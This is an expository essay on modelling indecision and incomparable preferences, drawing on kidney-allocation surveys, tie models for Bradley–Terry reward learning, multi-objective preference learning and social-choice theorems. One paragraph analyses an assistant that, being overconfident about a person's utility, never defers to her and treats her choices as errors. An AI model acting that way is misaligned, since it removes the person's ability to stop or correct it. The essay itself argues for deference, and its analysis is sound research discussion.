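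When participants could choose to flip a coin, Dom was not the best-fitting model for any of them. This is only limited evidence against the theory that people are undecided because their reasons conflict, since Dom is a crude version of that theory. It considers only a patient's worst feature and ignores how far ahead the patient is on the others. In this study's randomly drawn pairs, one patient is younger, drinks less and has more dependents in only about one pair in eight. With a threshold of zero and no randomness, Dom would therefore predict a coin flip for the other seven in eight. A negative threshold reduces the number of predicted flips by letting people choose a patient who is slightly behind on a feature, but Dom still ignores the size of the patient's advantages. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge that other models of conflict are possible.

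### Do the models beat logit under forced choice?

McElfresh and colleagues make the stronger claim that Min-δ and Max-δ both outperform ordinary logit whether or not people can flip a coin. If this holds for forced choice, it is important for designers of decision systems, because a survey with no coin-flip option would still contain traces of indecision that a better model could recover.

The forced-choice scores are puzzling, though. Min-δ and Max-δ both score −0.47, although in one people are undecided when patients are close and in the other when they are far apart. Min-U and Max-U are also opposites, and both score about the same as logit, which doesn't model indecision. Since the two δ models explain indecision in opposite ways, those explanations probably aren't what improved their scores.

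The δ models share a method of scoring the two patients. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, choosing A scores 1 and choosing B scores −1, a difference of 2. In the U models and the usual form of logit, the scores are the utilities themselves, so they differ by only 1. In effect, the δ models double every difference in utility.

This matters most if undecided people draw again. Their final choice then depends only on the difference between the two patients' scores, and the threshold drops out of the formula. Min-δ and Max-δ become the same model, logit with every utility doubled. This is why the better patient got 88% in the example, which is what Bradley–Terry gives for a lead of 2. Min-U and Max-U both become ordinary logit. We then couldn't infer a person's threshold or her reason for being undecided from her forced answers.

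Doubling makes a difference only because the researchers restricted the weights to between −1 and 1. Otherwise, logit could simply use weights twice as large. Suppose age is rescaled so that 25 becomes 0 and 70 becomes 1. Logit can then give a 25-year-old at most a 73% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical 70-year-old, while the δ models can go up to 88%. If someone always chooses the younger patient, the δ models will therefore predict her answers better, even if she is never undecided.

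Logit also scored lower on the answers used for fitting, with a median of −0.53 against −0.44 for both δ models. With unrestricted weights and a thorough search, logit would fit those answers at least as well as a δ model in which undecided people draw again, because it could reproduce that model exactly. A coarse search is unlikely to explain logit's lower score, since logit has the fewest parameters to fit, so the restriction on its weights is the more likely cause.

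The δ models could also have gained from allowing undecided people to toss a fair coin, which logit cannot represent. But the U models allow this too, and they did no better than logit. The δ models would gain the same amount from fair coins as the U models only if fair coins helped about as much for close pairs as for distant ones.

The limit on the weights would also explain two results that surprised McElfresh and colleagues. The first was that Max-δ fitted so well. It came first for 23% of people under forced choice but only 10% when they could flip the coin, and with the coin its median test score was no better than logit's. The second was that Max-U came first for 22 people with the coin but only one without it. McElfresh and colleagues suggested that people may use Max-U only when they can flip the coin, or that their assumptions about forced choice may be wrong. A simpler possibility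 is that under forced choice Max-U was compared with models that had twice its range.

This also suggests that they fitted the version of Max-U in the main text, which mixes "both good" with "too close". We'd expect that version to score about −0.55, as reported. The scores in the appendix proof double the differences in the same way as the δ models, so that version should have scored about −0.47, as they did.

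The neural network had no such limit, and it was the best method for 46% of the forced group. Many people may have answered more consistently than logit or even the δ models could represent, though overfitting makes it hard to be sure.

All of this is inferred from the published equations and scores, and it could be wrong. The appendix doesn't give the scores used for logit or say whether the researchers rescaled the features. If they entered age in years, a weight of −1 would be enormous, because being five years younger would give a patient a 99% chance of being chosen. The limit would then hardly affect age, although it could still affect drinks and dependents. The project's code, which McElfresh and colleagues say is available online, should show how they entered age. An easy test would be to fit logit again with weights between −2 and 2. If the limit is the cause, logit's score should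 rise to about −0.47.

### What is left when people can flip the coin

The evidence is better for the group that could flip the coin, because their answers record indecision directly. Max-U had the best median score, −0.83 compared with −0.90 for logit, and it doesn't double the differences in utility. Some people may therefore have flipped the coin more often when both patients had strong claims. If so, McElfresh and colleagues are right that people can be undecided even when two options are not nearly equal. But Max-U as written also requires the patients to be close in utility, so its score doesn't clearly show which of the two reasons made people undecided.

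The comparison with logit is uncertain here too, because it depends on how logit handled the coin flips, which the paper doesn't explain. Many economists would call Min-U itself a logit model with an option to choose neither, and it did slightly better than the version labelled logit.

Better-chosen questions could reveal more about the reasons for indecision than further analysis of these answers. The computer drew the patients at random, so the models probably made similar predictions for many of the 40 pairs. A survey could instead use pairs like those in the table of examples, with the same utility gap between the patients but very different levels of utility. Someone who flips the coin much more often for the higher-utility pairs fits Max-U, someone who does so for the lower-utility pairs fits Min-U, and someone who flips equally often for both fits Min-δ, Max-δ or Dom. Varying the gap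 would then separate Min-δ from Max-δ, and spreading the same gap over more features would test Dom.

Researchers could also ask people why they are undecided. On a poster about the project, McElfresh and colleagues list as an open question whether the reasons people give would match any of the models. If a respondent said "they both deserve it" and their answers fit Max-U, that would be more convincing evidence than the stated reason or the fit alone.

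## Can a learning algorithm treat incomparability as information?

McElfresh and colleagues kept their participants' coin flips and tried to explain them, but developers who train AI systems on human feedback usually discard such answers before training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model for chatbots partly on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,000 pairs of replies. Annotators had rated each pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers removed every pair rated 0 ("similar") and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining 36,000 pairs and some other data.

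One pair in ten was dropped this way, and the ratings don't show why an annotator chose 0. The scale has no rating for an annotator who can't weigh a correct but dull reply against a lively one with a small mistake. If she picks 0, the pair is dropped, and if she picks 1, it counts as a preference, with as much weight in this training as a 3.

Developers can also force a choice, or count an undecided answer as half a vote for each side. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites Christiano and colleagues (2017) as an example of current practice. Christiano and colleagues split the vote when people called two options equal and discarded the pair when people couldn't compare them.

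The first kidney study showed how half votes distort a majority, but they also distort the utilities of a single person. Suppose a respondent can't choose between patients A and B, or between B and A+, who is identical to A but has one drink fewer a day. She certainly prefers A+ to A. Each half vote pulls two utilities together, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives 50% only when they are equal. With one answer for each of the three pairs, the best fit puts A+ ahead of A by about 1.5, with B halfway between. The model then predicts that she would choose A+ over B 68% of the time, B over A 68% of the time, and A+ over A only 82% of the time, although she had no preference in the first two pairs and was certain about the third.

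### Models with ties

Statisticians worked out better ways to handle ties decades ago. In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley–Terry model for the smallest difference a judge can perceive. If A's lead in utility is δ and the threshold is η (eta), then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ − η))
P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + η))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With η at 1, equal options tie 46% of the time, and options that are 3 apart tie 10% of the time.

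In Davidson's 1970 model of ties, the two strict preferences have weights e^(δ/2) and e^(−δ/2), a tie has weight ν (nu), and each answer's probability is its weight divided by the total. The Min-δ model of coin flips is Davidson's model with the utilities doubled, so it was already fifty years old as a model of ties when McElfresh and colleagues used it.

Chen and colleagues (2025) built both tie models into direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. According to Drago and colleagues' summary, tied pairs made the ordinary method perform worse, but not when the training formula allowed for ties. So there may be less reason to discard tied pairs than current practice suggests.

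Another way to keep more of what annotators know is to record how strong their preferences are. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) train a model on judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, pushing it to leave a larger gap between the scores of the two replies when the preference is stronger. In their main test, the judgements came from scores that language models had given to replies. One version of the method predicted the preferred reply about 8 percentage points more often than the best alternative, but its accuracy improved on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. The method still puts every reply on a single scale. An annotator who can't compare two replies would probably mark that preference as the weaker one, so the replies would look nearly tied.

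Ties differ from incomparability, however. In both tie models, ties become rarer as the gap between the options on the single scale grows. But when two standards conflict, bigger differences between the options can make the choice harder. Someone who can't weigh 20 years of age against one dependent child is unlikely to find it easier to weigh 40 years against two. Nielsen and Rigotti found a similar contrast between ties and "I don't know" in their study of gambles.

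### Several utilities for one person

Economists represent incomplete preferences by giving one person several utility functions. She prefers one option to another only if every function gives it at least as much utility and at least one gives it more. If every function gives the two options equal utility, she is indifferent. If one function gives the first option more utility and another gives the second more, the options are incomparable to her.

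In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness, and argued that forcing a person to choose when she can't decide violates her rationality. In 2002, Efe Ok showed under what conditions a list of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok did the same for preferences over gambles, keeping the other axioms of expected utility theory.

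We can split the utility function from the worked example into two:

first utility = −0.04 × age
second utility = −0.3 × drinks + 0.5 × dependents

Patient A leads by 0.8 on the first utility and patient B leads by 1.1 on the second, so the patients are incomparable. If A cuts down from three drinks a day to two, B's lead on the second utility shrinks to 0.8, but the two utilities still rank the patients in opposite orders. A becomes the preferred patient only after matching B, with one drink a day and one dependent. Incomparability can therefore persist after a small improvement without the representation needing a threshold.

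The set of utility functions can be infinite. In the bail example, each possible value of r gives its own utility function, and these functions disagree on exactly the defendants in the disputed band.

An algorithm could also learn from the answer "I can't compare them". Suppose patient A is younger and patient B has more dependents. If we model the respondent with a single utility function, we learn from her choice of A that the age gap matters more to her than the difference in dependents. If she instead says she can't compare the patients, and means it, we learn that she judges age and dependents by different standards and has no fixed exchange rate between them.

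### Four answers instead of two

Drago and colleagues turn this idea into a learning method. They work on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which software learns how to act from people's comparisons of recorded sequences of actions. A person might compare two drives by a self-driving car, one faster and the other safer. She can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable.

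The method covers only indecision that comes from conflicting objectives. It does not cover a survey respondent who declines to choose because she believes the decision is not hers to make, and the algorithm could not tell from her answers that this was her reason.

The method gives each option one utility per objective, and the answer depends on the list of differences between the two options. The researchers require a model to behave sensibly in extreme cases:

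- If the first option is enormously better on every objective, "first is better" must be the most likely answer, and likewise for the second.
- If the options are equal on every objective, the most likely answer must be "equivalent".
- If each option is enormously better on at least one objective, the most likely answer must be "incomparable".

These requirements make the model harder to fit. Fitting means minimising a loss, which here is the negative log-likelihood. For the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with weighted features, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a program that always moves downhill ends up at the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the requirements has a convex loss for all four answers.

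One way to see why is to imagine a line of comparisons from (−x, x) through (0, 0) to (x, −x), where the two numbers are the first option's leads on two objectives. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both far ends, and "equivalent" in the middle. If every answer had a convex loss along this line, the loss of any answer that kept some probability at the far right would level off there. A convex curve that levels off to the right can't rise before then, so the answer's probability would never fall from left to right. Likewise, the probability of any answer that kept some probability at the far left would never fall from right to left.

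The probability of "incomparable" does not shrink to zero at either end of the line, so it must be constant along the line. It must also be below one half, because "equivalent" is more likely in the middle. "Equivalent" is less likely than "incomparable" at both ends, so its probability falls in both directions and must shrink towards zero. "First is better" and "second is better" therefore share more than half of the probability at each end. Neither can have all of that share, because "incomparable" must be more likely than each of them. So neither probability shrinks to zero at either end, and by the same reasoning both are constant. Only the probability of "equivalent" now changes along the line, which is impossible because the four probabilities must add up to 1.

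### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

The team's own model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities in the same way as the coin-flip models. With two objectives, if the first option leads by δ₁ and δ₂, the scores are:

first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
equivalent: α
incomparable: γ × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

α is the person's general inclination to call options equivalent, β is her general inclination to call them incomparable, and γ is her sensitivity to conflict. With more objectives, the first two scores use the sum of all the leads, and the last uses their standard deviation times the square root of the number of objectives. If there is only one objective and nobody can answer "incomparable", this becomes Davidson's tie model. If ties are also excluded, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

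If γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, and the first option leads by 2 on both objectives, the scores are 2, −2, 0.5 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 0.14, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.17, so the chance of "first is better" is 7.39/10.17, or about 73%. If the leads are 2 and −2 instead, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83. Raising e to the last score gives 16.9, out of a total of 20.6, so the chance of "incomparable" is about 82%. The table shows rounded figures for some other cases.

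| Leads | First is better | Second is better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (2, −1) | 13% | 5% | 13% | 68% |
| (4, −2) | 4% | under 1% | 2% | 94% |
| (5, 0.5) | 38% | under 1% | 4% | 58% |

Doubling the leads from (2, −1) to (4, −2) raises the chance of "incomparable" from 68% to 94%. In Davidson's model, by contrast, with the two leads added together and the same inclination to call a tie, doubling them would lower the chance of a tie from 42% to 35%.

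In the last row, the first option is better on both objectives, so it dominates, yet the model's most likely answer is "incomparable". This happens because the standard deviation measures how unequal the leads are, but not whether they favor different options. The team shows that with two objectives this error can't happen if γ is below about 0.71. With three objectives, values of γ between about 0.31 and 0.61 are certain to prevent the error and meet the original requirements. With four or more, no value satisfies both of the team's limits.

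### What the answers can reveal

If people answer according to this model, the version of it that best fits their answers will predict new answers well. The upper bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound.

However, because the loss isn't convex, a program may settle on a fit that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues can still bound the error of such a fit, but the bound includes an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people whose indecision the method is meant to capture. With two objectives, the team can avoid this by splitting the problem into many convex ones and taking the best solution. Nobody has found an efficient way to do this with three objectives.

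A model can also predict every answer correctly without revealing the objectives behind them. The answers always determine the sum of the utilities. With two objectives, they also determine each utility, except for which one comes first and the size of the conflict between them. A person who is very sensitive to small conflicts gives the same answers as one who is less sensitive to larger conflicts, so the researcher has to fix the sensitivity γ in advance.

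With three objectives, the answers reveal much less about the leads on each objective. Suppose the first option's leads are (3, 0, 0) in one comparison and (2, 2, −1) in another. Both lists add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation, so the model gives identical probabilities for the two comparisons, even though the first option dominates in one and the objectives conflict in the other.

Researchers could instead ask annotators about each objective separately. Dai and colleagues (2024), for example, collected one set of preferences about how helpful a chatbot's replies were and another about how harmless they were. This identifies the objectives directly, but it is more work for the annotators and assumes that the researchers already know the objectives.

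To use the four-answer method, researchers must specify how many objectives people have, but not what those objectives are. Drago and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since an engineer should know which criteria matter, such as speed and safety. It is a stronger assumption for moral choices. The kidney survey described each patient by three features, but a respondent may have fewer than three objectives. Someone who treats drinking and dependents together, as signs of what a patient deserves, has two, and someone who cares only about how many years of life the kidney will add may have one. Researchers could try several numbers and see which gives the best predictions of new answers. Finding the smallest number that fits a given set of preferences exactly is computationally intractable in general.

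The researchers have tested the method only on a simulated person. The software moved around a grid of 25 squares, and the objectives were to reach a corner, reach the top row and, in one version, avoid obstacles. In each of ten runs, the simulated person gave 5,000 answers generated by the same model that the researchers then fitted, with the correct γ supplied. With two objectives, the fit recovered the goal of reaching the corner almost exactly. With three, it assigned part of the penalty for being near obstacles to the other two objectives, as the theory predicts. These results confirm the mathematics, but people may not answer as the model assumes. For instance, people who flipped a coin between two kidney patients who differed by a single drink might not have chosen "equivalent", since almost everyone who had to choose favoured the same patient.

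### Forced answers and apparent mistakes

Instead, an algorithm could look for the conflicts in ordinary forced choices, using a pattern that Benavoli and colleagues derive. In their model, a person with two utilities and slightly varying weights looks like someone with one utility and some random error, but the size of the error depends on the pair of options. It is proportional to the difference between one option's advantage on the first utility and its advantage on the second, so it is largest when that option is better on one utility and worse on the other.

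In the earlier example, patient A is ahead by 0.8 on age and patient B is ahead by 1.1 on the rest. If the respondent usually gives the two utilities equal weight, and her weights typically vary by 0.1, B's average lead is 0.15 and the typical error is 0.1 × (0.8 + 1.1), or 0.19, so she chooses B about 79% of the time. If B were instead ahead by 0.15 on both utilities, the average lead would be the same, but there would be no error and she would choose B every time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability whenever the lead is the same, so it can't represent both pairs correctly.

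An algorithm could therefore search for conflict by looking for pairs on which people are unusually inconsistent. But people may also be inconsistent because a question is complicated. A consistent habit, such as always deciding by age when in doubt, would also hide the conflict completely.

Benavoli and colleagues worry more that designers will mistake conflict between a person's utilities for error. They analyse a software assistant that can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person who can stop it. If the assistant treats its estimate of the person's utility as certain and her answers as error-prone, deferring is never its best option, because she might stop a good plan by mistake. But she has made no mistakes about either of her utilities, and only seems error-prone because the survey made her choose between options she couldn't compare.

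Some researchers conclude that current methods of aligning AI with human preferences are flawed from the start, because they force people to choose between options they find incomparable. The argument is sound for an assistant that ignores its own uncertainty. An assistant that tracks its uncertainty may still do best to defer to a person, even one who makes mistakes. Letting people report incomparability helps, but it isn't the only remedy, and it may not be enough for an overconfident assistant, since people also make real errors.

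### Learning from sets of acceptable options

People can also express incomparability by keeping more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues describe a method in which a person sees a menu and selects every option she finds acceptable. The rule that connects menus to selections is called a choice function, and an algorithm can infer her utilities from it.

Their example uses a simulated person with two utilities. Offered one option worth 7.25 and 1.79 to her and another worth 9.47 and 3.05, she keeps only the second, which is better on both. Offered that second option and one worth 9.10 and 8.88, she keeps both, because each is better on one utility. From 100 selections among 60 options, the algorithm recovered the general shape of both utilities. It can't recover their exact values, because stretching either scale without changing the order would lead to the same selections.

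Menus of three or more options can show which rule a respondent follows when pairs can't. Suppose three patients score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on a respondent's two utilities. If she rejects only patients whom another patient beats on both, she keeps all three. If she keeps only patients who are the best on at least one utility, she drops the third. In any pair of these patients, each is better on one utility, so she would keep both under either rule.

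The simulation fixed the number of utilities at two and assumed that no two options were exactly equal in utility. On that assumption, anyone who keeps two options must be torn between them. Many of Bouacida's participants selected several paid tasks, apparently because they liked them equally. An algorithm that assumes no ties would infer conflicts that those people didn't have.

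## How should a group's preferences be combined when some members are undecided?

A transplant programme has to combine many people's answers into one decision, which would be a problem even with a perfect record of each person's indecision. McElfresh and colleagues illustrate this with 16 imaginary stakeholders and two options, X and Y. X wins by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose, but Y leads by 5 votes to 4 when people may say they are undecided, as 7 of them do.

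If the nine people who named an option would have stuck with it under forced choice, then six of the seven undecided people picked X when they had to choose, and one picked Y. Those six answers should probably count if forcing the choice brought out a slight but real preference, but they shouldn't if the six picked X because it was at the top of the page. The table shows how the result depends on how we treat the seven undecided people.

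| Treatment of the seven | X | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make them choose | 10 | 6 | X wins |
| Leave them out | 4 | 5 | Y wins |
| Give each option half a vote | 7.5 | 8.5 | Y wins |
| Let them go either way | 4 to 11 | 5 to 12 | Either could win |
| Count them against both options | 4 for, 12 against | 5 for, 11 against | No group preference |

Half votes can give a different result from letting the seven toss coins. With half votes, Y always wins. With fair coins, Y wins 50% of the time. X needs five of the seven tosses to win, which happens 23% of the time, and the other 27% are 8–8 ties.

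### Possible and necessary winners

McElfresh and colleagues leave open what is best for an undecided group, but suggest treating the question as finding the winner of an election with gaps in the votes. They point to *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2010). An option is a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of filling the gaps, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them. In the example, X and Y are both possible winners, but neither is a necessary winner.

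In a majority vote between two options, one is certain to win if its votes outnumber the other's votes and the undecided people combined. In the first kidney study, this was true of 11 of the 15 questions. On question 5, 37 people named the majority patient, 25 flipped the coin and nobody named the other patient. On questions 9, 10 and 13, the people who flipped could have reversed the result, and on question 1 they could have produced a 31–31 tie (using the corrected count of flips). But on all four questions, the patient who was ahead also won in the other group, where people had to choose, which suggests that the other patient was a possible but very unlikely winner.

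These calculations assume that the undecided people have a preference we haven't seen. Pini and colleagues distinguish an unknown preference, which might turn out to be anything, from incomparability, which is a complete answer and stays the same however the unknown preferences are filled in. A preference may be unknown because nobody has asked the person yet or because she wants to keep it private. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* makes the same distinction, and treats possible winners as sensible only for people whose preferences are complete but not yet fully known. A coin flip in the kidney survey could indicate either an unknown preference or incomparability.

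A person's earlier answers can narrow down an unknown preference. Suppose she prefers patient A to patient B, finds B and C incomparable, and hasn't compared A with C. She can't prefer C to A, because C would then also be better than B, and she has said it isn't. For the same reason, she can't be indifferent between A and C. So she must either prefer A to C or find them incomparable.

If the undecided people really can't compare the options, a group could use a stricter majority rule from *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues. Under this rule, the group prefers one option only if the people who prefer it outnumber everyone else, including those who can't compare the options. With two options, this gives the same results as looking for a necessary winner, so the kidney group would have a preference on the same 11 questions.

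With three options, the rule can produce strange results even when nobody disagrees. Imagine three people:

- Ada prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore X to Z.
- Bea prefers X to Y and can't compare Z with either.
- Cal prefers Y to Z and can't compare X with either.

Two of the three members prefer X to Y, and two prefer Y to Z, but only Ada prefers X to Z. So the group prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has no preference between X and Z, even though each member's preferences are transitive. Pini and colleagues show that this can't happen if the members' rankings are similar enough. A sufficient condition is that, however we turn everyone's preferences into full rankings, every set of three options contains one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last among the three.

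A group can also change how much each answer counts. *Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Endriss, 2019) presents a model, developed with Zoi Terzopoulou, in which a voter's impact depends on how many comparisons she provides. If every answer counts once, a kidney respondent who names a patient on all 15 questions has five times as much total influence as one who does so on only three. Giving both the same total influence makes each of the second respondent's answers count five times as much as each of the first's. That seems fair if the second respondent found the other 12 questions too hard, but it also gives people a reason to claim indecision on questions they don't much care about.

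### The cost of finding the winners

With two options, we can find the possible and necessary winners just by counting. With more options, the number of ways to fill in the missing preferences grows quickly. Even if we ignore ties and incomparability, 100 people can divide themselves among the six rankings of three options in about 97 million ways. With four options, there are 24 rankings and about 5 × 10²⁴ ways.

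Pini and colleagues prove that if all votes count equally and the number of options is fixed, the work grows only as a power of the number of voters, which computer scientists call tractable. That power can still be far too large for checking every case to be practical, as the figures for four options show. The problem is intractable for some common voting rules if votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do, or if the number of options is unlimited.

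Their proof for weighted votes uses a knockout contest in which A meets B and the winner meets C. The undecided voters have all said that they prefer A to C, but haven't said where they rank B. The other votes are balanced so that C can win only if voters with at least half of the undecided weight put B above A, so that B knocks A out, and voters with at least half put C above B. No undecided voter can do both, because anyone who puts B above A and A above C has put B above C. So C is a possible winner only if the undecided voters' weights can be divided into two groups with equal totals. This is possible with weights of 6, 10, 14 and 18, since 6 + 18 = 10 + 14, but not with 6, 10, 14 and 22. Four weights are easy to check by hand, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for a long list of large weights.

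Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, it is intractable even to produce a list of possible winners guaranteed to be at most, say, ten times too long. Walsh argues in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation* that the set of possible winners can be harder to compute than the necessary winner. But all these results concern the worst case, and Pini and colleagues accept that typical cases may be easy.

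A shortcut is available if the voting rule is monotonic, so that moving up in someone's preferences never hurts an option, and independent of irrelevant alternatives, so that the group's comparison of A and B depends only on how members compare A and B. In a shorter version of their paper, Pini, Rossi and colleagues show that we then need to fill in the missing preferences in only two ways for each pair, once entirely in A's favour and once entirely in B's. If the group ranks B above A both times, A can't win. If the group ranks no other option above A either time, A is a necessary winner.

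A researcher can also use this to decide when to stop asking questions. She can stop once every possible winner is a necessary winner. In the 16-voter example, Y is certain to win once four of the seven undecided people have chosen it, and X once five have, so she might need only four follow-up interviews.

### Arrow's theorem with undecided members

Independence is a demanding condition, and one of those in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining rankings. Arrow considered groups of at least two people with complete preferences over at least three options. He proved that if a rule is independent and always respects unanimous preferences, it has a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

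When members disagree about two options, the group could declare them incomparable, and Pini and colleagues show that this partly works. The Pareto rule ranks one option above another only if at least one member prefers it and everyone else prefers it or is indifferent. This rule is independent, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

A drawback of the Pareto rule is that it gives every member a veto. If one person prefers A to B, the group can never prefer B to A, and Pini and colleagues call such a person a weak dictator. The rule also depends on whether people who flipped the coin were indifferent between the patients or found them incomparable, which the kidney survey didn't record. On question 6, 55 people named the same patient, 7 flipped the coin, and nobody named the other patient. The rule ranks that first patient higher if all seven were indifferent, but the group has no preference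 if even one of them found the patients incomparable.

Arrow's problem largely returns when the group needs a clearer result. Pini and colleagues prove that if the group's best options, or its worst options, must all be tied with one another, any independent rule that respects unanimity has at least one weak dictator. If the group's ranking has to be complete, a weak dictator is a full dictator, because the group can no longer compromise by calling two options incomparable. Avoiding Arrow's theorem therefore requires letting the group remain undecided, as well as its members, which is a problem for software that must assign a kidney.

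The difficulty remains when the procedure chooses only winners instead of a ranking. With three or more options, if every option can win and nobody can ever gain by misreporting her preferences, there is again a weak dictator, here someone who always has at least one of her favourites among the winners.

### Weighted sums of undecided people

John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955 by using utilities instead of rankings. He assumed that the members and the group have complete preferences over gambles and maximise expected utility. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If the group also finds one option at least as good as another whenever every member does, none of the weights needs to be negative.

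*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extended this to people with several utility functions, like those in the previous section. The group has a set of weighted sums, each using one utility function from each member. The group prefers one option to another only if all the sums agree.

Suppose one member of a two-person group favours patient A by 0.5. The other has two standards, one favouring A by 0.8 and the other favouring B by 1.1. With equal weights, adding the first member's preference to each standard gives 1.3 for A and 0.6 for B, so the group is undecided. If the first member instead favours A by 1.5, the sums are 2.3 and 0.4, both for A, so the group prefers A even though the second member is still undecided. No vote count could give this result, because the result depends on how strong the preferences are.

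The group can also be more decided than its members. It could keep one sum, for example by averaging the second person's standards. With that average, she favours B by 0.15, and the group in the first case favours A by 0.35. The theorem allows this but doesn't justify weighting her two standards equally, which she never did.

A group can also be undecided even when all its members have made up their minds. If one person favours A by 0.5 and another favours B by 0.4, A wins with equal weights and B wins if the second person counts double, so a group that hasn't settled how much each person counts has no preference between them. A member's weight may also depend on the standard she uses. If she counts for a quarter of the total when she judges patients by age but three quarters when she judges them by their dependents, it is hard to say how much influence she has.

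An undecided member also weakens the condition behind the theorem. The condition requires the group to find A at least as good as B when every member does, so it doesn't apply when a member can't compare the two. Harsanyi's result also assumes gambles with known odds. Danan and colleagues note that when people have different beliefs about the odds, their preferences can't be combined in this way, even if everyone's preferences are complete. This problem would arise if kidney respondents disagreed about a patient's chances of survival.

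### What a pooled score leaves out

Harsanyi's framework distinguishes disagreement between people from indecision within one person. A single score fitted to forced choices, such as the 57% in the worked example, does not make this distinction. If 100 people must choose between A and B and 60 choose A, the other 40 may firmly want B, or they may be half of 80 undecided people who split evenly. Choosing A for the group goes against the wishes of 40 people in the first case and nobody in the second.

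In the first kidney study, nine of the 60 people who had to choose on question 5 picked the less popular patient, but none of the 62 who could flip a coin did, so much of the apparent opposition to the majority's choice may have been indecision.

Indecision about one pair of options can also change how a pooled model ranks another pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning in effect ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average share of the vote against the others. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, ranking the eight patients by how often people chose them gives the same order as ranking them by their fitted scores.

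Suppose 62 people rank A first, B second and C third, and 38 put B first but can't decide between A and C. We rank the options by their average share of the vote against each rival. If those 38 all pick C when they have to choose, A gets 62% against each rival, while B gets 38% against A and 100% against C, an average of 69%, so B ranks first. If we instead count each undecided person as half a vote for A and half a vote for C, A gets 81% against C and averages 71.5%, so A ranks first, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

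In her paper on heterogeneous preferences, Freedman proposed a way to preserve disagreement. She learned a distribution of preferences across people and drew from it when the simulated exchange ran, rather than fixing one set of scores for patients. But the underlying survey had forced everyone to choose, so the distribution included undecided people as if they had a preference.

### Predicting a group's next answer

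McElfresh and colleagues tested group models for two uses on the answers from their second study, which include coin flips. In the first use, a small panel of representatives, such as medical experts, makes the decisions. To test this, they drew 20 participants at random, fitted the models to half of each person's 40 answers and tested them on the other half. In the second use, a sample stands in for a whole population. For this, they fitted the models to half the answers of 100 participants and tested them on all the remaining answers, including those of participants left out of the fitting.

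They tried each of the five indecision models on the pooled answers, as well as three mixtures. The first mixture fits a separate model to each person and predicts with the model of a person picked at random, much like Freedman's method. The other two each combine two models with their own weights and thresholds, as if the group contained two camps. One uses only Min-δ models, in which people flip a coin when the patients are close in utility, while the other can use any of the five types. The table shows the average test log-likelihood per answer.

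| Method | 20 people, coin | 20 people, forced | Population, coin | Population, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Min-δ models | −0.88 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| Two models of any type | −0.86 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| One model per person | −0.90 | −0.51 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
| Min-δ | −0.90 | −0.48 | −0.87 | −0.53 |
| Max-δ | −0.90 | −0.46 | −0.95 | −0.52 |
| Min-U | −0.95 | −0.54 | −0.99 | −0.57 |
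| Max-U | −0.86 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.57 |
| Dom | −1.07 | −0.58 | −1.06 | −0.60 |
| Ordinary logit | −0.88 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
| Neural network | −1.55 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.51 |
| Random answers | −1.00 | – | −1.07 | – |

In the table, neither two-model mixture outperformed the best single model for the population. With the coin allowed, the single model Min-δ scored −0.87 and both mixtures scored −0.88. Under forced choice, the single model Max-δ tied with both mixtures. According to the paper's text, however, the mixtures do outperform the single models, as expected, because a mixture can represent anything a single model can. That flexibility guarantees a fit at least as good only on the answers used for fitting, and only if the search is thorough. On those answers, Min-δ and the two mixtures tied at −0.87 with the coin allowed.

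Fitting one model per person preserves the most disagreement, but it never beat Min-δ alone. Each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so it was imprecise. There may also have been little disagreement to preserve, since most participants' weights pointed in the same direction. A survey on a more divisive question would be a better test of mixtures.

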